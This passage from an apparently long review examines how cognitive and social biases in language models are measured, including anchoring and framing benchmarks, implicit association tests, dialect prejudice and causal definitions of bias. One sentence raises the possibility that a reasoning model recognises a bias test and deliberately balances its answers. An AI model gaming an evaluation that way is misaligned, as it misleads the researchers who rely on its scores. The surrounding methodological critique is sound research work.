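where each mean is the average number of the chosen option over ten runs, n is the number of options, and k is 1 or −1. The purpose of k is to make s positive when the model moves in the direction that people do. Suppose a model chooses option 5 (40%) on average without the anchor and option 7 (60%) with it. The anchor lies above the control answer, so k is 1 and s = (7 − 5) / 10 = 0.2. If the anchor were 10% and the average fell from option 5 to option 3, k would have to be −1 to give the same score.

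This score shows a bias only if the added feature is irrelevant, which is less clear here than in the original experiment. Tversky and Kahneman's participants could see that the number came from a wheel. A manager who hears "more than 87%?" might reasonably take it as a hint about what the company has in mind.

The loss-aversion test has a different problem, which is that its score measures which option a model prefers, and a preference is an error only if one of the options is the wrong choice. Both prompts offer the same two options in swapped positions: a certain gain of *a*, or a coin toss that wins λ × *a* or loses *a*. Because the positions are swapped, a model that prefers the same option both times gives answers at different points on the scale and gets a large score, while one that picks the first option both times gets zero. Malberg and colleagues use values of λ above 2 and write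 that the gamble then pays more on average. But its average payoff is *a*(λ − 1)/2, which exceeds *a* only when λ is above 3. With *a* = 100 and λ = 2.5, the gamble is worth 75 on average, so a model that takes the certain 100 maximises its expected payoff but still counts as loss-averse.

### Kraishan's experiment

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Psychologists often attribute anchoring and framing to fast, intuitive thinking that slower thought can correct, so Kraishan asked whether more reasoning would make models less biased. The experiment used 30 vignettes from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases, and seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. Reasoning models ran with limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, and with no reasoning where the software allowed it. Each prompt ran ten times in each condition,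 for a total of 12,350 calls.

| Bias | Mean score s | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: estimates move towards a number in the question | +0.163 | 0.037 |
| Framing: the choice depends on how the options are described | −0.336 | 0.010 |
| Escalation of commitment: continuing a failing plan because of past investment | −0.070 | 0.197 |
| Confirmation bias: discounting evidence against an earlier decision | −0.139 | 0.227 |
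| Loss aversion: losses weigh more than equal gains | −0.586 | 0.256 |
| Availability: judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind | −0.035 | 0.256 |

Anchoring had a positive average in all seven models. Framing, escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion had negative averages in all seven, which Kraishan reads as movement in the opposite direction from humans. Availability was close to zero and varied in sign.

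The p-value is the probability of an average at least this far from zero if the true average were zero, corrected for the number of tests. Only anchoring and framing have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. Each average comes from five vignettes, and asking the same five questions thousands of times doesn't show how the models would answer others. Loss aversion has the largest average, but its results vary so much between vignettes that the 95% interval runs from −0.914 to +0.031.

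Reasoning did not reduce the bias. To compare models, Kraishan averaged the absolute value of s. Reasoning models scored 0.031 higher than similar models without reasoning, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to +0.074. The interval includes zero, but even a reduction of 0.010 would be small, since the models without reasoning averaged between about 0.24 and 0.29 in the DeepSeek, OpenAI and Qwen families. The size of the bias also did not reliably fall in any model as it reasoned for longer.

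The amount of reasoning varied less than the limits did. Claude Haiku 4.5 used 437 tokens on average at the lowest limit and only 620 at the highest. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero, and the DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models often exceeded the lowest limit. The experiment can't show what happens when a model reasons about a decision at great length. A one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt lowered anchoring on all five vignettes, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect (p = 0.057).

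### Are the biases really reversed?

The negative scores conflict with those of Malberg and colleagues, who tested 20 models and found average scores of +0.41 for framing, +0.39 for anchoring and +0.33 for loss aversion. Only two of the 30 biases they tested had strongly negative averages. One was status quo bias, where the models preferred change. Kraishan suggests that the difference may come from newer models, averaging over ten runs or the small sample of vignettes.

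The formulas suggest another explanation. In its simplest form, the score of Malberg and colleagues is

m = k × (control answer − treatment answer) / (the larger of the two answers)

Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment from the control, while Kraishan does the reverse. Suppose a control prompt describes a plan by its success rate and the treatment prompt describes it by its failure rate. A model that reacts as people do might lower its rating from 6 to 4 on a seven-point scale. With k = 1, Malberg and colleagues' formula gives (6 − 4)/6 = +0.33, and Kraishan's gives (4 − 6)/6 = −0.33.

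Kraishan reports applying k as the benchmark specifies it, but does not list its values. Unless Kraishan also reversed k, a human-like framing effect would come out negative. Anchoring could be unaffected by the reversal, because the full version of Malberg and colleagues' formula can measure how far each answer lies from a reference value. If that value is the anchor, an answer that moves up towards a high anchor is positive under both formulas. A mismatch in sign would then produce much the same pattern as Kraishan's results. Checking the values of k would settle this. The findings about reasoning are safer, since the order of subtraction does not change the size of s.

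Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, also used these vignettes, with GPT-4o mini and versions of Llama and Qwen. From control to treatment, the average answer fell by 4.3, 7.7 and 2.7 percentage points. These drops do not confirm a reversal, because they are raw shifts across several biases, some of which would also lower people's answers. *CogBias* defines cognitive bias as a systematic deviation from a correct answer that a researcher can compute. For these business decisions, though, it counts an answer as accurate if it matches the model's own control answer, so a model that makes the same poor decision in both conditions is scored as accurate. Prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy on these items by 4.4%, but greatly reduced the models' tendency to choose whichever option came first.

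Ignoring the sign of the scores can make erratic answers look like strong bias. Malberg and colleagues included a program that picks options at random. Its average score for each bias was about zero, as expected, but the average size of its scores was 0.54, higher than the 0.32 to 0.41 of the language models. The same problem affects *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026), which put a neutral user message before the question and found larger scores in seven of eight models. In the smaller of two Llama models, the average size rose from 0.350 to 0.436. The extra message may have strengthened the biases or just made the answers less stable. Kraishan's averages over ten runs reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a model's answers can also change with small differences in wording that have nothing to do with the bias.

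In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models to multiple-choice questions on eight biases. The answers matched the human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Kraishan notes that two reasoning models in that study resisted framing better than the others but had no similar advantage on other biases.

### Reasoning and anchoring in other experiments

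Other researchers did find that reasoning reduces anchoring. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025), models negotiated prices with each other, and a reasoning model was less susceptible to the anchor. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) also reports that reasoning models had the lowest rate of anchoring.

A model's confidence in its answer may explain part of the disagreement. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confident and followed them when they were unsure, whether or not their own answers were right. A model can recall or work out the answer to a factual question, but the right share of a budget for promoting an invented service is much less certain and can't be worked out from the prompt.

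Jhang's experiment, published in November 2026, fits this explanation. It used factual questions and two anchors, one 1.5 times the true answer and the other the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt said either that the number came from an unrelated random generator or that it came from a reliable source. Jhang measured the effect with

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

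An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to them. With random numbers as anchors, Qwen3-8B, a small model running without reasoning, had an index of about 0.946. Its estimate after the high anchor was typically about 2.15 times its estimate after the low one. The larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.039, which corresponds to a difference of about 3% between the two estimates. The averages for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small.

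These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size and knowledge. Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for GPT-6.1 Sol and two versions of Gemini because these models already knew too many of the answers. The results do show that recent models can ignore a number when they know the answer and the prompt says the number is random. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.197, so the same change to a prompt can reduce anchoring in one model and increase it in another.

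### Anchoring in LLM judges

Anchoring also affects LLM judges. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest drop, 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

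Step-by-step analysis did not help here either. In a test with GPT-4.1 and one summary, the drop grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points when the prompt asked the model to assess each criterion separately. With a warning to disregard earlier scores, the drop was 0.46 points. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories. A wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but had no effect when the prompt included the warning.

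Whether these shifts are irrational depends on what information the judge had. The researchers knew that the scores were random, but the prompt presented them as genuine. A human examiner who learned that a colleague had given an essay 2 out of 5 would have some reason to look for faults, and Bayes' rule would support a small change in the mark. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore claim only that the judgments are not independent. This is still a problem for a company that wants independent second opinions, and the simplest solution is to leave the earlier score out of the prompt.

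It is also unclear whether the earlier score itself acts as the anchor. When GPT-4.1 graded one piece of creative writing, its score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4, and the drop was almost the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. If the model had started from the earlier score and adjusted too little, the lower one should have reduced its new score more. The model may have reacted mainly to being told that an earlier version had failed. On the summary, by contrast, a higher earlier score led to a higher new one.

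### Can a machine have a cognitive bias?

Torrielli (2024) argues in *Stars, Stripes, and Silicon* that language models do not have cognitive biases, because such biases come from cognitive processes that the models lack, such as perception, memory and problem-solving. In Torrielli's view, the models reproduce statistical patterns in text, so what looks like a cognitive bias is a bias in the language they learned from.

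Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) draw a similar conclusion from an experiment in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* They gave three models lists of patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a drug. In one such case, 40 of 100 treated patients recover, as do 40 of 100 untreated patients. The models rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 (no effect) to 100 (total effectiveness). The right answer was 0, but the ratings averaged 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the view that models repeat causal language without understanding it.

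That inference is weak, because people make the same mistake in such experiments and nobody concludes that they have no concept of cause. The scale also exaggerates the error, because when the right answer is the lowest rating, an uncertain model can only err by rating too high. We cannot tell from an error alone whether a system understands the question or what kind of process produced the answer.

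Kraishan avoids the question by defining bias as susceptibility to a feature of the prompt that should not matter. Under this behavioural definition, even a pocket calculator could have a cognitive bias if an irrelevant feature of its input changed its answers. The definition is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a model's advice is reliable. It keeps Tversky and Kahneman's standard of judgment, but they also used errors as evidence of the heuristics behind them, and the definition leaves out that explanation.

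This matters when someone uses the explanation to predict what a model will do. If anchoring came from hasty thinking, more reasoning should reduce it, but in Kraishan's experiment it did not. People often neglect base rates, but when the prompt stated all the numbers, the models in Jhang's experiment came close to the answers given by Bayes' rule. A list of human biases can therefore suggest what to test in a model, but it does not reliably predict the results.

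If Kraishan's signs are right, the reversed bias would still depart from the norm, because expected utility theory rules out a framing effect in either direction. But it would be hard to explain as an imitation of human text, since people's writing should push a model in the human direction. Kraishan suggests that post-training may have overcorrected the models, and that a system that maximises expected payoffs would produce the loss-aversion result. With λ above 3, such a system would take the gamble. Whether that counts as a bias again depends on the norm, because taking the gamble is optimal under expected value but reckless for someone who can't afford the loss.

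### Irrational but equal treatment

A cognitive bias need not favour any group. Suppose the prompt in the hiring example mentions an irrelevant high number, and this raises the invitation rate by 10 percentage points for women and men at both levels of experience. The model then invites 56% of the women and 74% of the men. The number has changed 20 of the 200 decisions, but the gap between women and men is still 18 points.

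An anchor can create a gap between groups if it differs between them. For example, a model might rate two equally good applicants, a man and a woman, at 70 out of 100 without an anchor. But the prompt includes the applicant's rating from an older screening program, which gave the man 60 and the woman 50. If the model moves 30% of the way towards the older rating, it gives the man 67 and the woman 64. The model applies the same rule to both applicants, and in doing so passes on part of the older program's unequal treatment.

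A model can discriminate without any cognitive bias. Expected utility theory requires consistent choices but does not restrict what a decision-maker may value. A recruiter who always prefers a man to an equally qualified woman, whatever the wording of the question, can satisfy all of the theory's rules.

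## Implicit bias: associations between groups and traits

Psychologists use the term "implicit bias" for associations that a direct question can miss. People who say that women and men are equally suited to a career may still associate careers with men faster than with women. Researchers have adapted the tests for such associations to language models, which also tend to give egalitarian answers to direct questions about gender or race.

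### The Implicit Association Test

Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, in 1998. In the version about gender and careers, names and words appear on a screen one at a time, and participants sort them as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, they press "e" for men's names and career words and "i" for women's names and family words. In another round, women's names share a key with career words and men's names with family words. Every item has a correct key in both rounds, and the computer records how long each response takes. The usual score is

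D = (mean time with the unstereotyped pairing − mean time with the stereotyped pairing) / standard deviation of all the times

Someone who averages 800 milliseconds when women share a key with careers and 700 when men do, with a standard deviation of 250, scores 0.4. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation keeps slow people from getting high scores just because all their times are longer. The score is relative, so it can't separate a strong link between men and careers from a strong link between women and family. It also depends on how researchers treat errors and very slow responses. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* warns that an effect can have causes unrelated to the groups.

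*The Implicit Association Test* (Ratliff and Smith, 2024) counts more than forty million completed tests on the website of Project Implicit, a research organisation. Psychologists still disagree about what those tests measured. In 1995, Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji defined implicit associations as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience", a definition that *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?* still uses. Many researchers took the scores to reveal personal attitudes that people could not or would not report. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes growing support for another view, that people automatically pick up the regularities of their environment. On this view, someone who has read thousands of stories about male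 managers will associate men with management whatever they believe about women, so the score reflects their surroundings at least as much as their character.

IAT scores correlate only weakly with what people say about their attitudes, and the strength of the correlation varies by topic. They also correlate weakly with other outcomes. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* compared how well the IAT and three similar tests predicted 250 outcomes. The IAT's average correlation was 0.079. Among the domains listed, it ranged from about 0.04 for age to 0.13 for attitudes towards Arabs. If scores and outcomes follow a normal distribution, a person above the median on the test has about a 52.5% chance of being above the median on the outcome, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

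Critics and defenders of the test draw different conclusions from such numbers. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* points out that an IAT effect is a difference in response times, not discrimination. But it warns against blaming the test for every low correlation, since researchers may have measured the behaviour badly. *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* reports a more favourable result for an outcome closely matched to the tests. White Americans' scores on tests about race and about Black hairstyles helped predict their support for a Black plaintiff who sued a company over discrimination against her natural hair. Each test improved the prediction even after the researchers accounted for the other test and participants' stated attitudes.

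### From reaction times to word lists

If people can absorb associations from their environment, a program that learns only from text might absorb them too. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan tested this with word embeddings. Their Word Embedding Association Test replaces reaction time with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists of numbers for two words point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For each name *w*, the test computes

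s(w) = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

and then compares the two groups of names:

d = (average s of men's names − average s of women's names) / standard deviation of s over all the names

If the average is 0.05 for men's names and −0.03 for women's, and the standard deviation is 0.05, then d is 1.6. Caliskan and her colleagues found the human pattern of associations in ten such tests, which covered flowers and insects, musical instruments and weapons, race, gender, age and illness. This supports the view that word statistics alone can produce these associations, but it doesn't show that people acquire them the same way.

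Companies often keep a chatbot's embeddings secret. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, therefore designed a test that needs only a prompt. The prompt lists words such as "wedding", "salary", "parents" and "office" in random order and tells the model to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is

bias = share of family words given to Julia + share of career words given to Ben − 1

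Suppose a model gives Ben 6 of the 7 career words and Julia 5 of the 7 family words. The score is 6/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.57. It would be 1 if every word followed the stereotype and −1 if every word went against it. A model that wrote "Ben" after all 14 words would score 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so a general tendency to pick one name does not count as a stereotype.

The formula printed in the article instead divides by the number of words each name received. In this example, Ben received 8 words and Julia received 6, so the result is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1 = 0.58. This formula is undefined when one name receives no words. The article's own worked examples divide by the length of each word list, as above, and so do Apsel and Jones.

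Bai and colleagues gave the test to eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, three sizes of Llama 2, and Alpaca, a small Llama-based model. They took 21 stereotypes from earlier research on people: nine about race, four about gender, three about religion and five about health, which included age. On average, the models showed 19 of the 21. The exceptions were negative associations with Asian and Hispanic names. In one answer, GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones. The larger models tended to score higher.

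GPT-4 had done well on ordinary bias tests. One of them includes questions that the text gives too little information to answer, and GPT-4 correctly identified 98% of these as unanswerable. So Bai and colleagues also tested whether the associations would affect decisions. In a typical prompt, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple who will run two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and then recommends who should lead each. The score is the share of decisions that follow the stereotype, and 50% counts as unbiased.

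Decisions leaned towards the stereotype on 19 of the 21 topics, though less strongly than the word associations did. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend a White candidate for an executive job and a Black candidate for a secretarial one. When the prompt described only one person and asked for a yes or no, the bias was smaller, and GPT-4 answered yes to 91% of questions about whether a female student should study science.

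The workshop prompt contains no information about who knows more about management, so the model has to invent it. If it describes Julia as a wedding planner, its recommendation follows from that description. This is good evidence that the model relies on stereotypes when it has no other information, but weaker evidence of how an employer's system would behave, because that system has real applications to read.

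In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a blog post about the preprint, Jessica (2024) questions whether the result is surprising. Like Resnik, she doubts that post-training can remove the offensive associations that a model learns from text, and she points out that some associations with gender are worth keeping. For example, she expects that women in Western countries do more yoga than men, and a model without this association would represent the world less accurately. The scoring formula treats an equal split as unbiased for any pair of word lists, so researchers have to separate offensive associations from useful ones when they choose the lists.

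### Reasoning lowers some scores

Apsel and Jones repeated the word association test with newer models, using 15 of the stereotypes and running each 50 times per condition. They tested whether a model's scores would change if it reasoned before answering. In people, the IAT is meant to capture fast associations, and deliberate thought usually brings answers closer to a person's stated values.

| Model family | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
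|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

When Apsel and Jones switched on reasoning in Claude Opus 4.1, the average share of words that followed the stereotype fell from about 79% to 59%. Both Claude scores come from the same model, but the GPT scores come from two, GPT-4.1 and o3, so other differences between those models may explain part of GPT's drop. Switching on reasoning hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. Llama 3.3 had no reasoning switch, so they told it to think step by step, which made no difference.

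A second experiment helps explain the drop. Apsel and Jones replaced the names with words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear near positive or negative words, and replaced the stereotyped traits with plainly pleasant and unpleasant words. For example, "cause" has a negative association because people write about causing damage, and "restore" has a positive one because people write about restoring peace. If reasoning weakened learned associations in general, these scores should also have fallen. They did not fall in any model family, and in GPT and Claude they rose slightly, though not significantly.

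Reasoning therefore seems to have affected stereotypes in particular, perhaps because post-training had taught some models to avoid them. Differences between topics fit this explanation. The largest drop was for the association between Black people and guilt, which is widely known as a harmful stereotype. Scores for skin tone barely changed, and "light" and "dark" have many meanings unrelated to people. By contrast, more reasoning did not reduce anchoring in Kraishan's experiment.

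A reasoning model may also recognise the test and deliberately balance its answers. Apsel and Jones accept that reasoning models might be less biased or might just score lower on this task. The score alone doesn't show which is true. A model that balances its answers on a list of words may not do the same when it reads applications.

### What "implicit" can mean for a model

In people, an implicit association is supposed to be fast and hard for them to notice. Neither idea applies easily to a language model. A standard model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so its speed is little evidence of how hard a pairing was. Nobody has shown whether a model can inspect its own associations, but when it writes "career – Ben", the association is visible in the output.

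Some researchers have looked for a substitute for reaction time. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, object that most work on implicit bias in language models examined only the answers, not the process behind them. They counted reasoning tokens and found that o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 used more of them for pairings that went against common associations. This measure is closer to the original test, but more tokens do not necessarily indicate a slower association. A model might write more because its reasoning addresses whether the pairing is offensive.

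In *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, Cohen and Kincaid (2026) measured implicit bias through models' errors. Each prompt gave a model one word, such as "salary", and two options, such as "male + career" and "female + family". Half the prompts reversed the pairing, to "female + career" and "male + family". The correct option was always the one containing the word's category (here, career), so gender was irrelevant. They measured how much more often a model was right with the stereotyped pairing, and excluded invalid answers so that refusals would not count as errors.

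In the careers test, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 8.6 percentage points more often with the stereotyped pairing. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, both too small to distinguish from zero. These are rough estimates because each model saw only 80 words per condition. Nothing in Bai and colleagues' prompt determines whether "salary" belongs to Julia or Ben, whereas Cohen and Kincaid's task has a right answer, which the models mostly gave. An association can therefore decide a model's answer when the prompt leaves the choice open but be too weak to override a clear rule.

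Bai and colleagues call a bias implicit if an indirect test reveals it, and say that this implies nothing about consciousness in models or people. They also warn against comparing their scores directly with those of the human test. In this sense, "implicit" refers to the difference between what a model does when asked about a stereotype and what it does when a task merely gives it an opportunity to use one. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, distinguish implicit and explicit bias from intrinsic and extrinsic bias, which researchers often confuse with them. Intrinsic bias is in the model's internal representations and extrinsic bias is in its output, while "implicit" and "explicit" describe how openly a bias appears. A model's output can contain both implicit and explicit bias.

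Some models show a gap between direct and indirect tests on some topics. Liang and Mahmoud (2025), in *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 in five languages and found that age had the lowest bias of any category on direct questions and the highest on the word association test. But *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), a study of attitudes to a Dutch street language, found that models with stronger stereotypes on a word association test also tended to have stronger ones in their direct ratings. The rank correlation was 0.58 when the association test did not name the language varieties and ethnic groups, and 0.67 when it did. A gap is still possible, because every model could score higher on one test than on the other while the models' order stayed much the same.

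### Prejudice against a dialect

A model can also respond to a group that the prompt never mentions. Sociolinguists have long studied this in people by playing recordings in different dialects and asking listeners to judge the speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to language models. The researchers gave models texts in African-American English and in Standard American English and measured the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives describing the writer.

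The models linked African-American English with traits such as "dirty" and "lazy", even when the two texts had the same meaning. They were also more likely to assign its speakers to less prestigious jobs and to convict them in hypothetical trials. Larger models and models trained on human feedback were not reliably less biased. This bias is more clearly hidden than the one in the Julia and Ben test, because a person who reads the prompt sees no mention of race and may not realise that the model has responded to race.

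Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, studied what happens when a model sees both dialects at once. They used 2,019 tweets in African-American English, each paired with a Standard American English version written by a paid annotator. Three models rated both versions of each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. The effect size for each trait is the average difference between the two versions' ratings, divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the standard version scores half a point higher on average and the standard deviation is 1, the effect size is 0.5, which is conventionally medium.

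When the models rated tweets one at a time, they favoured the standard version on nearly every trait, but many effects were small. Ratings of how articulate a tweet was showed some of the largest effects, between about 0.59 and 0.69. Most effects grew in side-by-side comparisons, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3, though some other versions of Llama did not show the same growth. Annotators may also have tidied up a tweet's style while changing its dialect, which could explain part of the difference in ratings.

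This matters because employers often have to rank applicants. Suppose the hiring model rates two equally good applicants, a man at 71 and a woman at 70. If the company invites everyone above 60, both get an interview. If it has one place and takes the higher score, the man gets it, and so does the man in every other pair with the same scores. Comparing applicants can therefore turn a small bias into a large difference in outcomes even if the ratings don't change. Kondapally and colleagues found that the ratings often change too.

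Kondapally and colleagues also told the models which dialect each tweet was in. In side-by-side comparisons, this increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. They present this as a conflict with Hofmann's finding that prejudice doesn't show in models' output when race is explicit. But the two results may be compatible, because the label named a dialect and not a group of people. Post-training may have trained the models to describe African Americans favorably without removing their bias against the way some African Americans write.

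Training Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same rating reduced the effect for some traits and increased it for others. The improvements in separate ratings did not reliably carry over to direct comparisons.

### Do association scores predict decisions?

Association tests would be most useful if they could predict unfair decisions before a model is deployed, but early results were discouraging. In 2021, Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared bias in embeddings with bias in applications across hundreds of trained models and found no reliable correlation. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) cites other work showing that different embedding measures correlate poorly even with one another, which means they cannot all be good predictors of the same decisions.

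Those results may not apply to current systems. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that early studies mostly used older word embeddings and tasks such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, and that findings on later models are mixed. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the conflict to mismatched tests. In one earlier study, researchers measured internal stereotypes by comparing the probabilities of paired sentences, but measured stereotypes in the output by running a classifier on answers to a different set of prompts. A low correlation between the two measures could then reflect the difference in tests, much as a badly chosen outcome can make the human IAT look useless.

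The relationship can be much stronger when the two measures are better matched. *RPAM* (Hodel, West and Caliskan, 2026) calculates how likely a model is to continue a word with each of several others, and rescales these probabilities so that they sum to 1. This measures whether a word is linked more strongly with "pleasant" terms than with the alternatives. For 399 words, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the pleasantness ratings that the same model, a version of Mistral, gave when asked. But most of the words had nothing to do with social groups, and rating a word is a very different task from choosing an employee.

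Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4's associations with its decisions by giving it the word association test and then the matching decision task. Each increase of 1 in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.68. If a model with a score of 0 made such a decision half the time, one with a score of 1 would make it about 73% of the time. GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions better than OpenAI's embeddings did.

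However, both tasks were in a single prompt. By the time GPT-4 recommended someone for the management workshop, its context already contained a list in which it had paired "management" with Ben or Julia. It may have matched its recommendation to that list, which would inflate the correlation. An employer's model does not write such a list before it reads an application. The decision also closely resembled the association test, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

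Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested associations and decisions separately in eight recent models, using Chilean surnames, some of which are associated with the country's elite. In the association test, a model saw a surname and had to divide 100 points among universities of different prestige, and among types of secondary school. In the decision test, it scored 192 invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with an elite surname, with a common one and with no surname, in otherwise identical profiles.

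Elite surnames received more high-status points than common ones in all eight models, although the difference in GPT-5.4 Nano could have been due to chance. They also received more points than rare surnames without elite associations, so rarity alone does not explain the difference. Elite surnames had a far smaller effect on the models' decisions.

| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Effect on decisions, in standard deviations |
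|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.031 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.095 |

For five of the eight models, the results ruled out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. The largest standardised effect was in Llama 4 Maverick, which had one of the weakest associations. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.201 (p = 0.633).

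That correlation proves little by itself, because with only eight models the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.8. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) shows how misleading such small samples can be. In its pilot with eight models, altruistic associations had a correlation of −0.63 with altruistic behaviour. In the full study the correlation was +0.22 and not significant, partly because many models were close to the maximum association score. The Chilean experiment provides stronger evidence in its results for individual models, since Gemini and Claude had very strong associations but made almost no use of them in their decisions.

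The candidates' profiles probably explain much of the difference from Bai's results. Each profile contained four pieces of relevant evidence, while Julia and Ben came with none. In the main test, the prompt also said how much weight to give the evidence, but removing the weights did not produce a reliable preference for elite surnames either. A stereotype can influence a decision more when the application contains little information or the criteria are vague, so an employer should test a model on applications like those it actually receives. Strong associations can still do harm in other uses, such as writing stories or guessing a user's background.

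Suppose the model in the hiring example scores 0.57 on the test with Julia and Ben. It might still judge applicants by experience alone, so the score does not show that its association of men with careers causes the 10-point difference between men and women with the same experience. A score of zero would not rule out unequal treatment either, because the test covers only the words on its list.

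## Bias as an unjustified direct causal effect

In the hiring example, the model invites men 10 percentage points more often than women with the same experience. Traag and Waltman define causal bias as a direct effect that people judge unjustified. Before this difference can count as bias under their definition, someone has to show that gender affects the invitations and that the effect is direct. A causal diagram helps with both tasks, but it can't show whether the effect is justified.

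### Reading a causal diagram

A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows. The arrow X → Y means that changing X would change Y even if every other variable in the diagram stayed fixed. The arrows may not form a loop, because a variable would then be a cause of itself. In the version that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, each variable also has an equation. A simple diagram of the hiring example has the arrows gender → experience, experience → invitation and gender → invitation, with these equations:

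experience = f(gender, background factors)

invitation = g(gender, experience, background factors)

To find the effect of a change, we replace a variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculate every variable that depends on it. If we set every applicant's gender to "man" and then to "woman", the difference in invitations is the total effect of gender. If we also fix everyone's experience at "long", we get the direct effect among people with long experience. The rest of gender's effect is indirect and passes through experience, the mediator. If this diagram is complete, the 10-point difference in the records is the direct effect.

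Two variables can also be associated when neither affects the other, and this association is called a spurious effect. Suppose older applicants have more experience and the model favours older people. Age is then a confounder, a common cause of experience and invitation, so applicants with more experience would get more invitations even if the model ignored experience.

A collider is a variable that two arrows point into. Suppose a company interviews everyone who has long experience or a strong test result. Of 100 applicants, 25 have both, 25 have only the experience, 25 have only the test result and 25 have neither. Among all 100, experience and test results are unrelated. But among the 75 interviewed, everyone with a weak test result has long experience, compared with only half of those with a strong one. Looking only at the interviewed applicants creates an association that doesn't exist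 among all 100.

Researchers "condition on" a variable when they compare only cases with the same value of it or control for it in a regression. Conditioning on a mediator or confounder blocks the association that runs through it, but conditioning on a collider creates one, so controlling for more variables can make an estimate worse. Traag and Waltman borrow the term "causal salad" for the habit of adding every factor that might be relevant and treating any remaining difference as a causal effect.

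### Biases and disparities

Traag and Waltman illustrate their definitions with a hypothetical university. Gender affects how much researchers publish, and both publications and citations affect who gets a faculty position. People consider the effect of gender on publications unjustified, but think it is reasonable to appoint productive and highly cited researchers.

gender → publications → faculty position ← citations

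There is a gender bias in publications but not in faculty positions, because no arrow leads directly from gender to faculty positions. Faculty positions do have a gender disparity, which is a direct or indirect effect with at least one unjustified step on its path. A single bias therefore makes everything downstream of it unfair with respect to gender.

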